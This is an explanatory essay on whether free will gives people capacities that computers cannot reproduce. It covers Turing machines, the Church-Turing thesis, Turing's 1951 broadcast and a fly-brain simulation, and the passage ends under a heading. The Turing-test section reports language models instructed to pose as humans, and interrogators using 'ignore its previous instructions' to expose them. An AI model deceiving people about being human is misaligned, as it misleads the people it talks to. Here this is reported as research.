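# Does any human action need free will that a computer could not reproduce?

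## The question and the terms it needs

Whether a computer could do everything a human being can do is a question in the philosophy of mind and in the theory of computation, the mathematical study of what step-by-step procedures can and cannot do. One answer is that, at least in principle, a computer with the right program could reproduce any human ability, including reasoning and the invention of new methods. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, traces the name "artificial intelligence" to a 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. Its four authors gave a version of this answer when they conjectured that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The opposing answer is that human beings have free will, programs do not, and free will may let people do things no program can do.

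Suppose a student has to prove that the square root of 2 is not a fraction. After a direct argument fails, she decides to assume that it is a fraction and look for a contradiction. Those who answer no hold that her decision came from what she had learned, the state of her brain that afternoon and perhaps some chance, and that a program could reach the same decision from the same materials. Defenders of free will reply that she could have decided otherwise, even with everything up to that moment exactly as it was. Even if they are right, a program might find the proof without such freedom. The dispute is therefore about capacities, where a capacity is something a person can do, judged by the resulting behaviour and not by how it feels. Finding the proof and catching a ball are both capacities in this sense.

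### Algorithms and a very small machine

An algorithm, such as long multiplication, is a finite list of exact steps that someone can follow without judgement. Logicians also speak of an "effective method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one: the instructions are exact and finite in number; they lead to the result in finitely many steps; a person could carry them out with only paper and pencil; and they demand no insight, intuition or ingenuity. The last condition is important here because people tend to credit insight and ingenuity to free choice.

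In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced this informal notion with a precise model, now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a table of rules fixes what the machine writes, which way the head moves and which state the machine enters next.

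The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Turing Machines* includes a machine that adds two whole numbers. A row of n + 1 ones on its tape stands for the number n, so zero is a single 1, and a 0 separates the two numbers. To add 1 and 1, the machine starts in the first of its four states, A, at the left end of 1 1 0 1 1. In A it replaces the 1 under the head with a 0, moves right and enters B. In B it moves right past every 1 until it reaches a 0, which it replaces with a 1, then moves right and enters C. In C it moves left past every 1 until it reaches a 0, then moves one square right and enters D. In D it replaces a 1 with a 0, moves right and halts.

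| Step | State | Square scanned | Symbol there | Action | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1st | 1 | write 0, move right, enter B | 0 1 0 1 1 |
| 2 | B | 2nd | 1 | move right | 0 1 0 1 1 |
| 3 | B | 3rd | 0 | write 1, move right, enter C | 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 4 | C | 4th | 1 | move left | 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 5 | C | 3rd | 1 | move left | 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 6 | C | 2nd | 1 | move left | 0 1 1 1 1 |
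| 7 | C | 1st | 0 | move right, enter D | 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 8 | D | 2nd | 1 | write 0, move right, halt | 0 0 1 1 1 |

Three ones remain, which stand for 2. The same rules add any two whole numbers, and no step calls for an understanding of addition.

A function is computable if some Turing machine can work out each of its values in finitely many steps. Turing also proved that a single universal machine can do the work of any other once that machine's rules are written on its tape. Ordinary computers are universal in this way, apart from their limited memory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) explains. The same entry explains that computers cannot compute everything, although many people believe they can. There are only as many Turing machines as whole numbers, because their rule tables can be listed one after another. The functions of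 whole numbers form a larger infinity, so most of them are not computable. A well-known example is the halting function, whose value at n is 1 if the nth Turing machine eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever.

### Two theses that share a name

The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following rules. A "computer" was then a person whose job was to calculate, and Turing's main argument was an analysis of a clerk at work. The clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols, see only a limited number of squares at once, and pass through only finitely many states of mind that matter to the calculation. A finite table can therefore list which operation the clerk performs in each state on seeing given symbols, however rich the state may be, and a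 machine can follow the same table. Turing did not regard this as a mathematical proof, and the logician Kurt Gödel objected that the mind constantly develops, so the number of its states might grow without limit. Most computer scientists nevertheless accept the thesis.

The Church-Turing thesis is only about rote work. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2*, presented it as the claim that human thought cannot solve any problem that a Turing machine cannot solve, and concluded that free will would appear to contradict it. Church and Turing gave no argument for that much larger claim. A student who finds a proof by insight is not doing rote work, so her freedom could not contradict what they did argue for. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls a closely related mistake the "Church-Turing fallacy", which is to suppose that the thesis shows mental processes to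 be computations. This mistake is easy to make. The blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* describes a philosopher's astonishment at finding it in a newly printed encyclopedia article under their own name.

Extending the argument from clerks to brains requires a claim about nature. The physical Church–Turing thesis is that a universal computer can simulate every physical process. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each published a version in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more careful version, taken from Copeland and Oron Shagrir, in which a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. This version allows for approximation because many physical quantities seem to vary continuously, while a Turing machine works in separate steps with separate symbols and cannot match an arbitrary continuous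 quantity exactly.

The Church–Turing thesis could be true even if the physical thesis is false. Suppose a natural process took one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. It would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds, so it could find any value of the halting function by running the machine in question and checking whether it ever stopped. Calculating what no Turing machine can compute is called hypercomputation. Even if such a process existed, a clerk with pencil and paper could not calculate anything more than before, so Turing's arguments about clerks would still hold.

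Nobody has found such a process, but whether the physical thesis is true is still an open question. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave obeying the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can start from computable conditions and later behave in a way no Turing machine can approximate. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature. Practical difficulty in simulating a process is much weaker evidence against the thesis. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, Aaronson discusses a problem physicists have when they simulate certain particles on a grid, and warns against calling part of physics non-computable just because the first method of simulating it failed.

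### What it means to simulate chance

A simulation is a computation whose outputs match those of a process to a stated accuracy. Some physical processes appear to be random. If a process is random, the simulation's outputs must follow the same probabilities to that accuracy, but the simulation does not have to predict each event.

Physics gives only probabilities for when a radioactive atom will decay. If the atom's half-life is one hour, the probability that it is still intact after t hours is 1/2ᵗ. A program can simulate the decay by taking a random number u between 0 and 1 and reporting a decay after log₂(1/u) hours. If u is 0.25, for instance, the reported time is two hours. The reported time is later than t hours whenever u is smaller than 1/2ᵗ, which happens with probability 1/2ᵗ, the same as for the real atom. The program will hardly ever name the moment at which a particular atom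 decays, but over thousands of runs its decay times will have the same spread as real ones. Nothing more can be asked of it, since a second real atom would be no better at predicting when the first will decay.

The same goes for people. If the student switches to a proof by contradiction seven times in ten when she is stuck, a simulation of her should do so equally often, but it need not switch on the same occasions.

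A plain Turing machine has no source of random numbers, because its state and the symbol under its head fix every step. Some philosophers and physicists therefore ask whether true randomness, if there is any, refutes the physical thesis as it stands. The thesis can be amended to let the program use results from a random device, such as a die or a radioactive source. Turing described "choice machines", whose next step depends on an outside device or operator. Allowing a random device does not concede that human action needs free will, since nobody supposes that a die has free will.

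### The simulation argument

With these terms in hand, the case for the computer comes to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Every human capacity shows itself in physical behaviour, such as speech, writing or movement.
2. That behaviour follows laws of nature, which either fix what happens or fix how probable each outcome is.
3. A computer, with a random element if the laws involve chance, can simulate whatever follows such laws, as accurately as the capacity requires.
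4. Therefore a computer with suitable sensors and limbs can reproduce every human capacity.

Being able to simulate the brain on a computer would not make the brain a computer. Programs model rivers and planetary systems, and few people conclude that a river computes. The argument also does not rest on the Church–Turing thesis. Premise 3 is a form of the physical thesis, so its truth depends on facts about nature, in particular about nervous systems, and researchers have begun to simulate small ones. The philosopher John Searle, a critic of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1992 that a digital computer could demonstrably simulate the operations of the brain. He thought this followed trivially from Church's thesis, which it does not, though he may have been right that the brain can be simulated.

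The conclusion is also about what is possible in principle. Some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply, and a program that takes a year to work out where a ball will land is too slow to catch it. In practice, nobody would catch a ball by simulating a whole human brain, and a much simpler program might do. The simulation is meant to show that at least one program would have the capacity.

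Rapaport puts the burden of proof on those who doubt that thinking is computable. Computability is a mathematical notion, he argues, so only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of thinking is not computable, and no such argument has won general acceptance. This is fair, but it does not address premise 2, because no theorem could settle whether human behaviour follows laws at all. Free will bears on that question.

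### Where free will could make a difference

Philosophers use "free will" to mean different things. Libertarian free will is the power to choose in a way that earlier events do not settle and that is not mere chance. Kurzweil calls it purposeful activity that is "neither determined nor random". Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if earlier events settle it, usually provided that it comes from the person's own reasons and nobody forces it. Other philosophers deny that anyone has free will. Kurzweil associates one such view with the logical positivists of the early twentieth century. It holds that the mind consists of matter and that natural law allows only determination and chance, which leaves no room for free will.

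A compatibilist can accept the whole simulation argument. If the student's reasons and brain state settled her decision and the decision was still free, then premise 2 is true of her, and her freedom doesn't prevent a program from finding the proof. Someone who denies free will has even less reason to object. Only libertarians might have grounds to object, and not all of them do. Some hold that the laws of nature give a free choice definite odds without settling it. On that view, the student really could have gone either way, with a seven in ten chance of choosing as she did. Premise 2 allows for this, and a program that drew from the same odds would find as many proofs as she does. Such a libertarian may still insist that her choice was her own doing in a way that the fall of a die is not, but that claim is about who deserves the credit and adds nothing to what she can do.

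To resist, a libertarian has to go further and say that free choices follow no laws, not even laws of probability. This denies premise 2, and if it is true, the simulation argument fails, but the conclusion might still be true. Each time the student gets stuck, she either carries on or tries a contradiction, and a program with a coin can do either too. For her freedom to give her a capacity that no program has, her free choices would have to be correct in cases where no program could match her, even with a random element. She might, for example, reliably give correct values of an uncomputable function, or know hidden facts without using her senses or inference (clairvoyance). Other people could detect either ability by checking her answers.

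Premise 1 is harder to dispute. A power counts as a capacity in the sense used here only if it sometimes affects what someone says or does. Perhaps there are inward resolves that never affect a word or a movement, and someone might call these the real exercise of free will, but a power limited to such resolves would not be a capacity in this sense.

### Reproducing a capacity and having an experience

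Even if the simulation argument is sound, it is only about behaviour. Its premises do not settle whether a computer that reproduced everything a person does would experience anything. Two well-known objections to thinking machines are about this question.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, introduced the first of them, the Chinese room. He imagines himself alone in a room, following a program for responding to Chinese characters that people slip under the door. He knows no Chinese and understands none of the messages, but by manipulating symbols as the program directs, he sends back replies good enough that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, and that creating a mind artificially would require duplicating the causal powers of the brain. Many philosophers reject the inference, some because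 they think the room as a whole might understand Chinese even if the man inside does not. Their disagreement hardly matters for the present question, because Searle grants that a program could produce a competent speaker's replies and disputes only whether running it would produce understanding.

The other objection comes from the computer scientist Robert Marks (2022), who argues in *Why You Are Not — and Cannot Be — Computable* that biting into a lemon is a "non-algorithmic" task. He holds that no software could duplicate the experience, just as no description of the juice and the wince would convey the taste to a man born without taste or smell. From examples like this, he infers that computers will never replace lawyers or physicians.

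This argument conflates a non-computable function with an experience. The halting function is non-computable because it has definite values and no Turing machine produces them all. The taste of a lemon has no values to produce, so calling it non-computable in that sense is neither true nor false. Marks gives no reason why a program with a chemical sensor could not do what a taster does, such as wince, call the fruit sour, or rank ten lemons by sharpness, and he accepts that algorithms may include random elements. To extend the argument from the taste of lemons to the work of lawyers, he would have to show that having experiences enables a lawyer to do something that no process without them could do, which he may believe but the lemon example does not show.

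Only some simulations produce the thing they simulate. Searle often pointed out that a computer model of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and a simulation of experience may likewise produce no experience. But Rapaport observes that a program that composes in the style of Bach does write music, whether or not the music is good. A proof that a program prints is also a proof, and a student who can follow it has no reason to call it only a simulation.

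An epistemic method is a way of finding things out, such as a proof technique, an experimental design or a rule for choosing between hypotheses. People who accept the simulation argument usually infer from it that a program could copy any epistemic method a human can use, and could also copy whatever people do when they invent a new one.

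## Turing's 1951 broadcast on machines and free will

### Descartes's two tests

In part five of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes argued that some things people do with their bodies require a rational soul. He thought the rest of nature, including animals, worked by the arrangement and contact of physical parts. He imagined a machine that looked like a human being and copied human actions as far as possible, and proposed two tests for telling it from a real person.

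The first test is conversation. Descartes could conceive of a machine that uttered words, even words that fitted what someone had just done to it, such as a cry of pain when touched in a certain place. But he held that it could not arrange words in different ways to answer whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest human beings can. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, follows this test from Descartes into modern linguistics.

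Descartes's second test covers action in general. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ground of Reason* (Wayfarer, 2025), he allows that a machine might do many things as well as people do, or better, but says that it would "infallibly fail in others". He explains that human reason is a "universal instrument" that serves in all kinds of situations, whereas a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action.

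Both tests concern capacities, since anyone can run them by talking to the machine and watching what it does. Descartes predicted that every machine would eventually fail them, but his explanation was wrong. The adding machine in the previous section has only four states, yet it adds every pair of whole numbers without a separate arrangement for each pair. A universal machine can do the work of any Turing machine without changing its parts. This doesn't show that some program could hold a good conversation, so Descartes's prediction might still have been right, but it needed a better argument.

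### From a calculating machine to a brain

On 15 May 1951, BBC radio broadcast Turing's talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* He wanted to show that it was "not altogether unreasonable" to describe digital computers as brains. His argument begins with universality. A computer cannot replace a bulldozer or a telescope, he said, but it can replace any rival calculating machine, meaning any machine that takes in data and later prints out results. The programmer has the computer work out what the other machine would print, and then print the same. If a brain is a machine of this sort, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

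Turing listed three assumptions. First, the brain has to be more like a calculator than a bulldozer, which he thought was safe to assume because nobody was proposing to imitate feet or jaws. Second, its behaviour has to be predictable by calculation, at least in principle. He admitted that nobody knew how to do the calculation, and that the astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics made it impossible even in theory. Third, the computer needs enough storage and speed. Turing thought existing machines might be fast enough but would need at least a hundred times the storage of the computer at Manchester. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) had put that computer's storage at about 165,000 binary digits. A hundred times as much is roughly two megabytes, which is less than many phones use to store one photograph.

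The assumption about prediction is stronger than the argument needs. In the 1950 paper Turing discussed the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what such a machine would print when asked for the value of π. But the computer could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. The same reply works against Eddington if the brain's behaviour follows definite probabilities.

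Turing thought the real difficulty was that nobody knew what program to write. He compared the task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to put on it. Imitating a more complicated brain would require a larger computer, though not a more complicated one, and a more complicated program. He still believed that people would find such a program, and that by the end of the century a machine would probably answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely difficult to guess whether the answers came from a man or a machine.

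### Two ways out, and one that Turing left out

Turing then raised the objection from free will. Behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but a programmed digital computer's behaviour is completely determined. He saw two ways to resolve this. The feeling of free will that everyone has may be an illusion, or people may really have free will but nothing in their behaviour reveals it. In the second case, he said, a machine's imitation of a man would be a "mere sham", however good it was. He did not know how anyone could decide between the two.

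On either view, free will gives people no capacity that a machine would have to lack. But Turing left out the possibility that matters most for the present question, that free will is real and does show in behaviour. Nothing he said about free will counts against this possibility, and his argument excludes it only by assuming that the brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation. A libertarian who thinks free choices follow no laws would reject that assumption.

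A calculation by Turing helps to show what evidence of such free will might look like. In another text of about 1951, quoted by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, he imagined giving each learning machine a tape of random noughts and ones to settle its choices. If a teacher overrode one machine's tape at ten points, about one in 1,024 machines left to their own tapes would make the same ten choices by luck. A person who chose correctly far more often than luck would predict, on questions where no program could do better than luck, would have a power that no program has.

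### A roulette wheel, radium or a hidden rule

Turing said that whichever view of free will was correct, a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will. To achieve this, engineers could make its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He added that this was not really necessary, because they can easily design machines that seem quite random to anyone who doesn't know how they work. In his 1950 paper he suggested basing a machine's choices on the digits of π.

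Suppose a program imitates the student from the previous section, who switches to a proof by contradiction seven times in ten when she is stuck. Each time, the program takes the next decimal of π and switches if the digit is below 7. The first twenty decimals are 1 4 1 5 9 2 6 5 3 5 8 9 7 9 3 2 3 8 4 6. Fourteen of them are below 7, so the program switches fourteen times, in no obvious order. Someone who knew the rule could predict every switch, but to everyone else the program would look as irregular as one that used radium.

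Using the digits of π differs from using radium in two ways. Mathematicians have not proved that the ten digits occur equally often in π in the long run, and a program that uses them will make the same choices again if someone restarts it, which radium would not. But a person who only watches the program would hardly notice either difference, and nobody can restart the student to check whether she would have chosen otherwise.

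Turing did not think that chance made a machine free. He wrote in 1950 that people sometimes describe a computer with a random element as having free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself". Proudfoot suggests this is because a machine with a roulette wheel could have behaved differently only because the wheel might have stopped somewhere else, which is not what people usually mean when they say someone could have acted otherwise.

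### A will that moves atoms

Turing had once held a view much closer to Descartes's. In "Nature of Spirit", an early unpublished essay of uncertain date, he observed that instruments are themselves made of atoms and electrons, so nobody can know the exact state of the universe on the smallest scale. He concluded that physics no longer supported the old theory that human actions are predestined as eclipses are. He wrote that people have a will that can determine what the atoms do in a small part of the brain, or possibly all of it, and that the rest of the body amplifies the effect. He also believed that a living body holds on to a spirit, which finds a new body after death.

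Eddington had published a similar theory in *The Nature of the Physical World* in 1928. Turing borrowed the book from his school library for a total of nearly three months in 1929 and 1930. However, Proudfoot warns that because nobody knows when Turing wrote the essay, one can speak only of similarities.

Information Philosopher's *Arthur Stanley Eddington* reprints the relevant pages of the book. Eddington started from the premise that quantum theory gives only probabilities. In his example, 500 atoms are in the same state, and about 400 will move to one lower state and 100 to another, but the theory doesn't specify which atoms will do which. He argued that if physics leaves several behaviours open to a brain, the decision between them is what people call volition. He denied that this decision had any cause.

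Eddington then noticed that heat and collisions constantly disturb the atoms in a brain, so a decision could hardly depend on one or two of them. He asked whether anyone could pick out an atom in Einstein's brain whose wrong jump would have put a flaw in the theory of relativity. The mind would therefore have to act on large groups of atoms at once and "tamper with the odds" on what they do. He saw that atoms in a conscious brain would then behave differently from atoms in a stone. He said he would prefer to avoid this hypothesis, but he could not see how else decisions could move the body.

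This amounts to a prediction about brains, though Eddington had no measurements to support it. Even if it were true, a computer might not be at a disadvantage. Suppose that whenever someone decides to raise her right hand, 450 of the 500 atoms go to the first state instead of the usual 400. Physicists would have to amend their laws, but a programmer could then use the new odds. Only a change in the odds that followed no law would undermine the simulation argument. Eddington later became more doubtful. In 1939 he wrote that if behaviour within the quantum limits is a matter of chance, volition does not decide it, and if it is not, the quantum limits are irrelevant.

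In the 1951 broadcast, Turing mentioned Eddington only as someone who doubted that the brain's behaviour could be predicted. Some readers, including Scott Aaronson and the physicist Seth Lloyd, think Turing believed the mind is indeterministic, or at least unpredictable or uncomputable. Proudfoot disagrees, and points out that Turing's later writings contain no clear reference to uncaused events. The hidden rule supports her reading, because if Turing had thought that free will required real chance, he would hardly have said that a deterministic machine would do just as well.

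### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace raised the best-known objection to Turing's view in the 1840s, over a century before his broadcast. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

Turing agreed that this described how people used computers in 1951. A mathematician planned the whole calculation in advance, and the fewer surprises, the better. But he thought readers were tempted to take it to mean that a machine could do *only* what people know how to order it to do. He said that a machine that works properly does only what its programmers order, but they may not know what their orders will lead to, just as someone can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that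 nobody had anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

In his 1950 paper, Turing also wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect. He blamed the belief that machines cannot surprise us on a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. Very few people who have learnt long division know whether 1,000,003 is prime, for example, even though they know enough to work it out.

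Surprise alone is poor evidence of originality, since a roulette wheel can surprise people without originating anything. This is presumably why Turing also asked for something interesting. He doubted that people would pass a stricter test, because nobody can be certain that their original work did not develop from something a teacher taught them. He expected that programming a machine to think would be rather like teaching, and so would take more than asking people for their methods and turning the answers into instructions.

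### A free machine or an imitation of one

Scholars disagree about whether Turing thought such a machine would really be free. On Copeland's reading, he was explaining how to imitate a free agent. Even if the brain is partly random, a deterministic computer with a hidden rule can convincingly imitate the brain's behaviour. The computer's appearance of free will is then a sham, but one can still reasonably call it a brain.

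Proudfoot attributes a bolder view to Turing. In a 1948 report, he had called intelligence an "emotional" concept, meaning that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Philosophers now call such concepts response-dependent. On one account of colour, for example, an apple is red because it looks red to normal observers in normal light, although none of its particles has a colour. Proudfoot treats free will the same way: something has it if and only if, in actual normal conditions, it appears to normal observers to have it. For a learning machine, she suggests, the normal observer is a teacher who trains it without knowing how it works inside. If the machine came to appear to such a teacher to show initiative, it would really be free, even if a rule fixed its every step. She considers this a new form of compatibilism.

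Turing's remark that a machine could originate something fits Proudfoot's reading better than Copeland's. Copeland also leaves out a condition. Turing called the imitation a sham only if free will is real and hidden, and he said he did not know whether it was. But Proudfoot quotes no passage in which Turing calls free will itself an emotional concept. Turing's second way out, that people have a free will that never appears in their behaviour, is also hard to reconcile with her account, in which having free will is a matter of appearing to have it.

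A further difficulty is that her account seems to make freedom depend on ignorance. Turing said in 1952 that once people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they no longer regard what it does as thinking. If freedom is similar, a neuroscientist who understood the student's brain well enough would no longer see her as free, and it isn't obvious why the ignorant teacher should count as the normal observer. But the dispute doesn't affect what machines can do, since both readings allow a deterministic machine to behave as a free person does.

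### Conversation as a test

Turing's 1950 paper replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. In the usual version, now known as the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about a billion binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

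Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with 126 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Each interrogator talked to a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, for up to five minutes. Three of the four programs, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and Llama 3.1 from Meta, were large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of human writing. The fourth was ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, included to check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent. In some games, the researchers also instructed GPT-4.5 and Llama to pose as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The analysis covered 1,023 games, and the table gives the percentage in which the interrogator took the program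 for the human.

| Program | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 with the persona were right only 27 per cent of the time, far below Turing's 70 per cent. Even without the persona, they were right only 64 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5 and 62 per cent against Llama. Turing's prediction was about 25 years too early, and his estimate of the storage was much too low. The Llama model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and storing them would take over four hundred times his figure even at one binary digit each.

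GPT-4.5's 73 per cent win rate also shows that it was not a perfect simulation of a human player, which would win half its games. Something in its messages seemed more human to interrogators than the real humans' messages did, and an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73 per cent of the time. The conversations were short, with a median of eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games, and those who said something strange, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, were more often right.

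Later work has given similar results, but none settles the matter. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) lists the study by Jones and Bergen as published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, a language and culture that the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. In 36 games, 17 of the judges' final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model passed by the researchers' preregistered criterion, but with so few games, judges who could spot it six times in ten might easily have produced the same figures. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players guessed correctly in 68 per cent of games overall and in 60 per cent of games against a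 bot, which is better than chance.

Descartes's first test was whether a machine could reply aptly to whatever people say, and programs can now do this well enough to mislead ordinary people for five minutes. He might answer that a longer or more expert examination would still expose every machine, which these experiments cannot rule out. But he claimed that no machine could do what the dullest people can, and little of that claim is left if finding the failures now takes an expert. The experiments do not settle his second test, because typed conversation leaves out most of what people do with their bodies.

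### Is ordinary speech free?

Some philosophers and linguists reply that the Turing test looks for the wrong thing. Carchidi, drawing on the linguist Noam Chomsky, argues that ordinary speech has three features at once. It is free of stimuli, in that a speaker's surroundings may prompt a remark but do not cause it. Someone who sees a red chair may mention its colour, say that her grandmother had one like it, or say nothing. Speech is also unbounded, since people can always form new sentences to express new thoughts. And it is appropriate, since other people recognise a remark as fitting and may have had similar thoughts. Carchidi concludes that human speech is "neither determined nor random yet it is appropriate".

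Carchidi argues that a language model, by contrast, produces an output whenever it receives an input, and never declines to answer or starts a conversation unless instructed to. He says its replies are appropriate only because engineers have trained it to serve a purpose. In his view, passing the Turing test would not change this, because the machine has no choice about taking part.

The conclusion that speech is not determined goes further than the evidence for it. That evidence comes from Chomsky's 1959 objection to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who tried to explain what people say by the stimuli around them. Chomsky argued that nobody can identify the stimulus until the speaker has spoken. This is a good objection to Skinner, but the speaker's brain, with everything it has stored over a lifetime, could still determine what she says. The program that consults π, for example, switches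 in no obvious order and for no cause that anyone could find in its surroundings, yet a rule determines every switch.

The preprint *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* (2026) defends the same position and responds to this kind of reply by arguing that even a complete map of the processes in a speaker's body would not explain why her words suit the occasion. That may be true, but a program that reproduced those processes would produce equally suitable words, whether or not anyone understood why they were suitable.

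A programmer could also easily supply the behaviour that Carchidi says is missing, by giving a language model a memory of past conversations, a random timer that prompts it to write to people, and permission to ignore messages. According to the preprint, random triggers are not enough, because the resulting behaviour must be independent of identifiable stimuli and other people must find it appropriate without treating the machine as an extension of themselves. Suppose that a woman and a program both write letters on unpredictable days, and that readers find the letters equally apt. By the preprint's standard, only the woman's letters could be creative. But that difference lies in where the letters come from, so it is not a difference in capacity.

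In the preprint, Carchidi says that silicon does not in principle rule out this freedom for machines. Carchidi also grants that an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but calls such systems productive but unfree. To show that people have a capacity no program could have, the argument would need to identify remarks that people can make but no program could produce, even one with a random element and a memory. Neither work identifies any such remarks.

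### Something beyond computation

A computer scientist can accept everything Turing proved and still believe that people have something computers lack. On one such view, computation explains much of what the brain does, including memory, perception, reasoning and learning. Something else, perhaps a soul, gives people an inner view of themselves and, together with the brain's computing power, produces free will, emotions and desires. People who hold this view may admit that they cannot prove it or explain how a soul would act on a brain, but may still find it hard to believe that a computation could establish that it exists by reflecting that it is thinking, as Descartes did.

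Someone who believes in the soul can hold that a computer cannot need company without predicting any difference in behaviour. Babies sometimes cry because they need someone to hold them. If that need makes a baby cry more when it is alone and stop when a parent picks it up, a programmer can copy the pattern, and the believer can accept this while denying that the computer has the need. The believer would have to predict a difference only if they also thought the soul made the baby cry in a lawless way that no program could match.

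## The simulated brain of a fruit fly

Premise 3 of the simulation argument is that a computer can simulate whatever follows the laws of nature, including nervous systems. The most direct test is to copy an animal's nervous system into a program, give both the same stimuli, and compare how they respond. Nobody can do this with a human brain yet, but neuroscientists have done part of it with the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, which can walk, fly, find its way over long distances and form lasting memories.

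### Making the wiring diagram

Neurons affect one another mainly at junctions called synapses. A wiring diagram, or connectome, records which neurons form synapses with which others, and how many. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented the first connectome of an adult fly's whole brain. Another team had already cut a female's brain into thin slices and photographed them under an electron microscope, which shows even a neuron's finest branches. Dorkenwald's team aligned the images, and software traced each neuron from slice to slice. Biologists, trained proofreaders and volunteers then corrected the software's mistakes, and a separate program found the synapses.

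The finished diagram contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Earlier diagrams at this level of detail covered a nematode worm, with about 300 neurons, and a newly hatched fly larva, with about 3,000. The new diagram describes only one fly, but its strong connections largely match those in a partial map of another fly's brain.

A wiring diagram alone is not enough to simulate a brain. It may show that 200 synapses lead from one neuron to another, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how the second neuron responds.

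### One neuron, one step at a time

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, supplied these missing rules and turned the diagram into a program with 127,400 neurons. They used one of the simplest models of a neuron, known as "leaky integrate-and-fire". The program keeps two numbers for each neuron: its voltage v, and the input g that it is still receiving from other neurons. With both in millivolts and time in milliseconds, the equations are:

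dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

A neuron without input rests at −52 millivolts. Input pushes the voltage up, a leak pulls it back towards rest, and the input itself fades within a few milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45, the neuron fires. Its voltage then returns to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. Its firing also changes the input to each neuron it connects to, by 0.275 millivolts per synapse after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. That input rises if the firing neuron excites others and falls if it inhibits them. The researchers inferred which neurons excite and which inhibit from predictions of the chemical each one releases.

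Suppose that a neuron is at rest when a signal arrives through 200 excitatory synapses. Its input jumps to 200 × 0.275 = 55 millivolts. If the program moves forward in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the voltage rises in the first step by 0.1 × 55 / 20 = 0.275 millivolts, from −52 to −51.725. The input falls by 0.1 × 55 / 5 = 1.1, to 53.9. In the second step the voltage rises by 0.1 × (53.9 − 0.275) / 20, or about 0.268, and it keeps rising until the neuron fires at the 42nd step. With 100 synapses instead of 200, the voltage would peak at about −47.7 and fall back, and the neuron would not fire unless other signals arrived in time.

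A clerk with pencil and paper could do each of these steps. Simulating one second of the fly's brain activity takes 10,000 steps for each of 127,400 neurons, so at one step a minute the clerk would need about 2,400 years. Shiu and colleagues' simulation took about five minutes on a single processor thread.

### What the program got right

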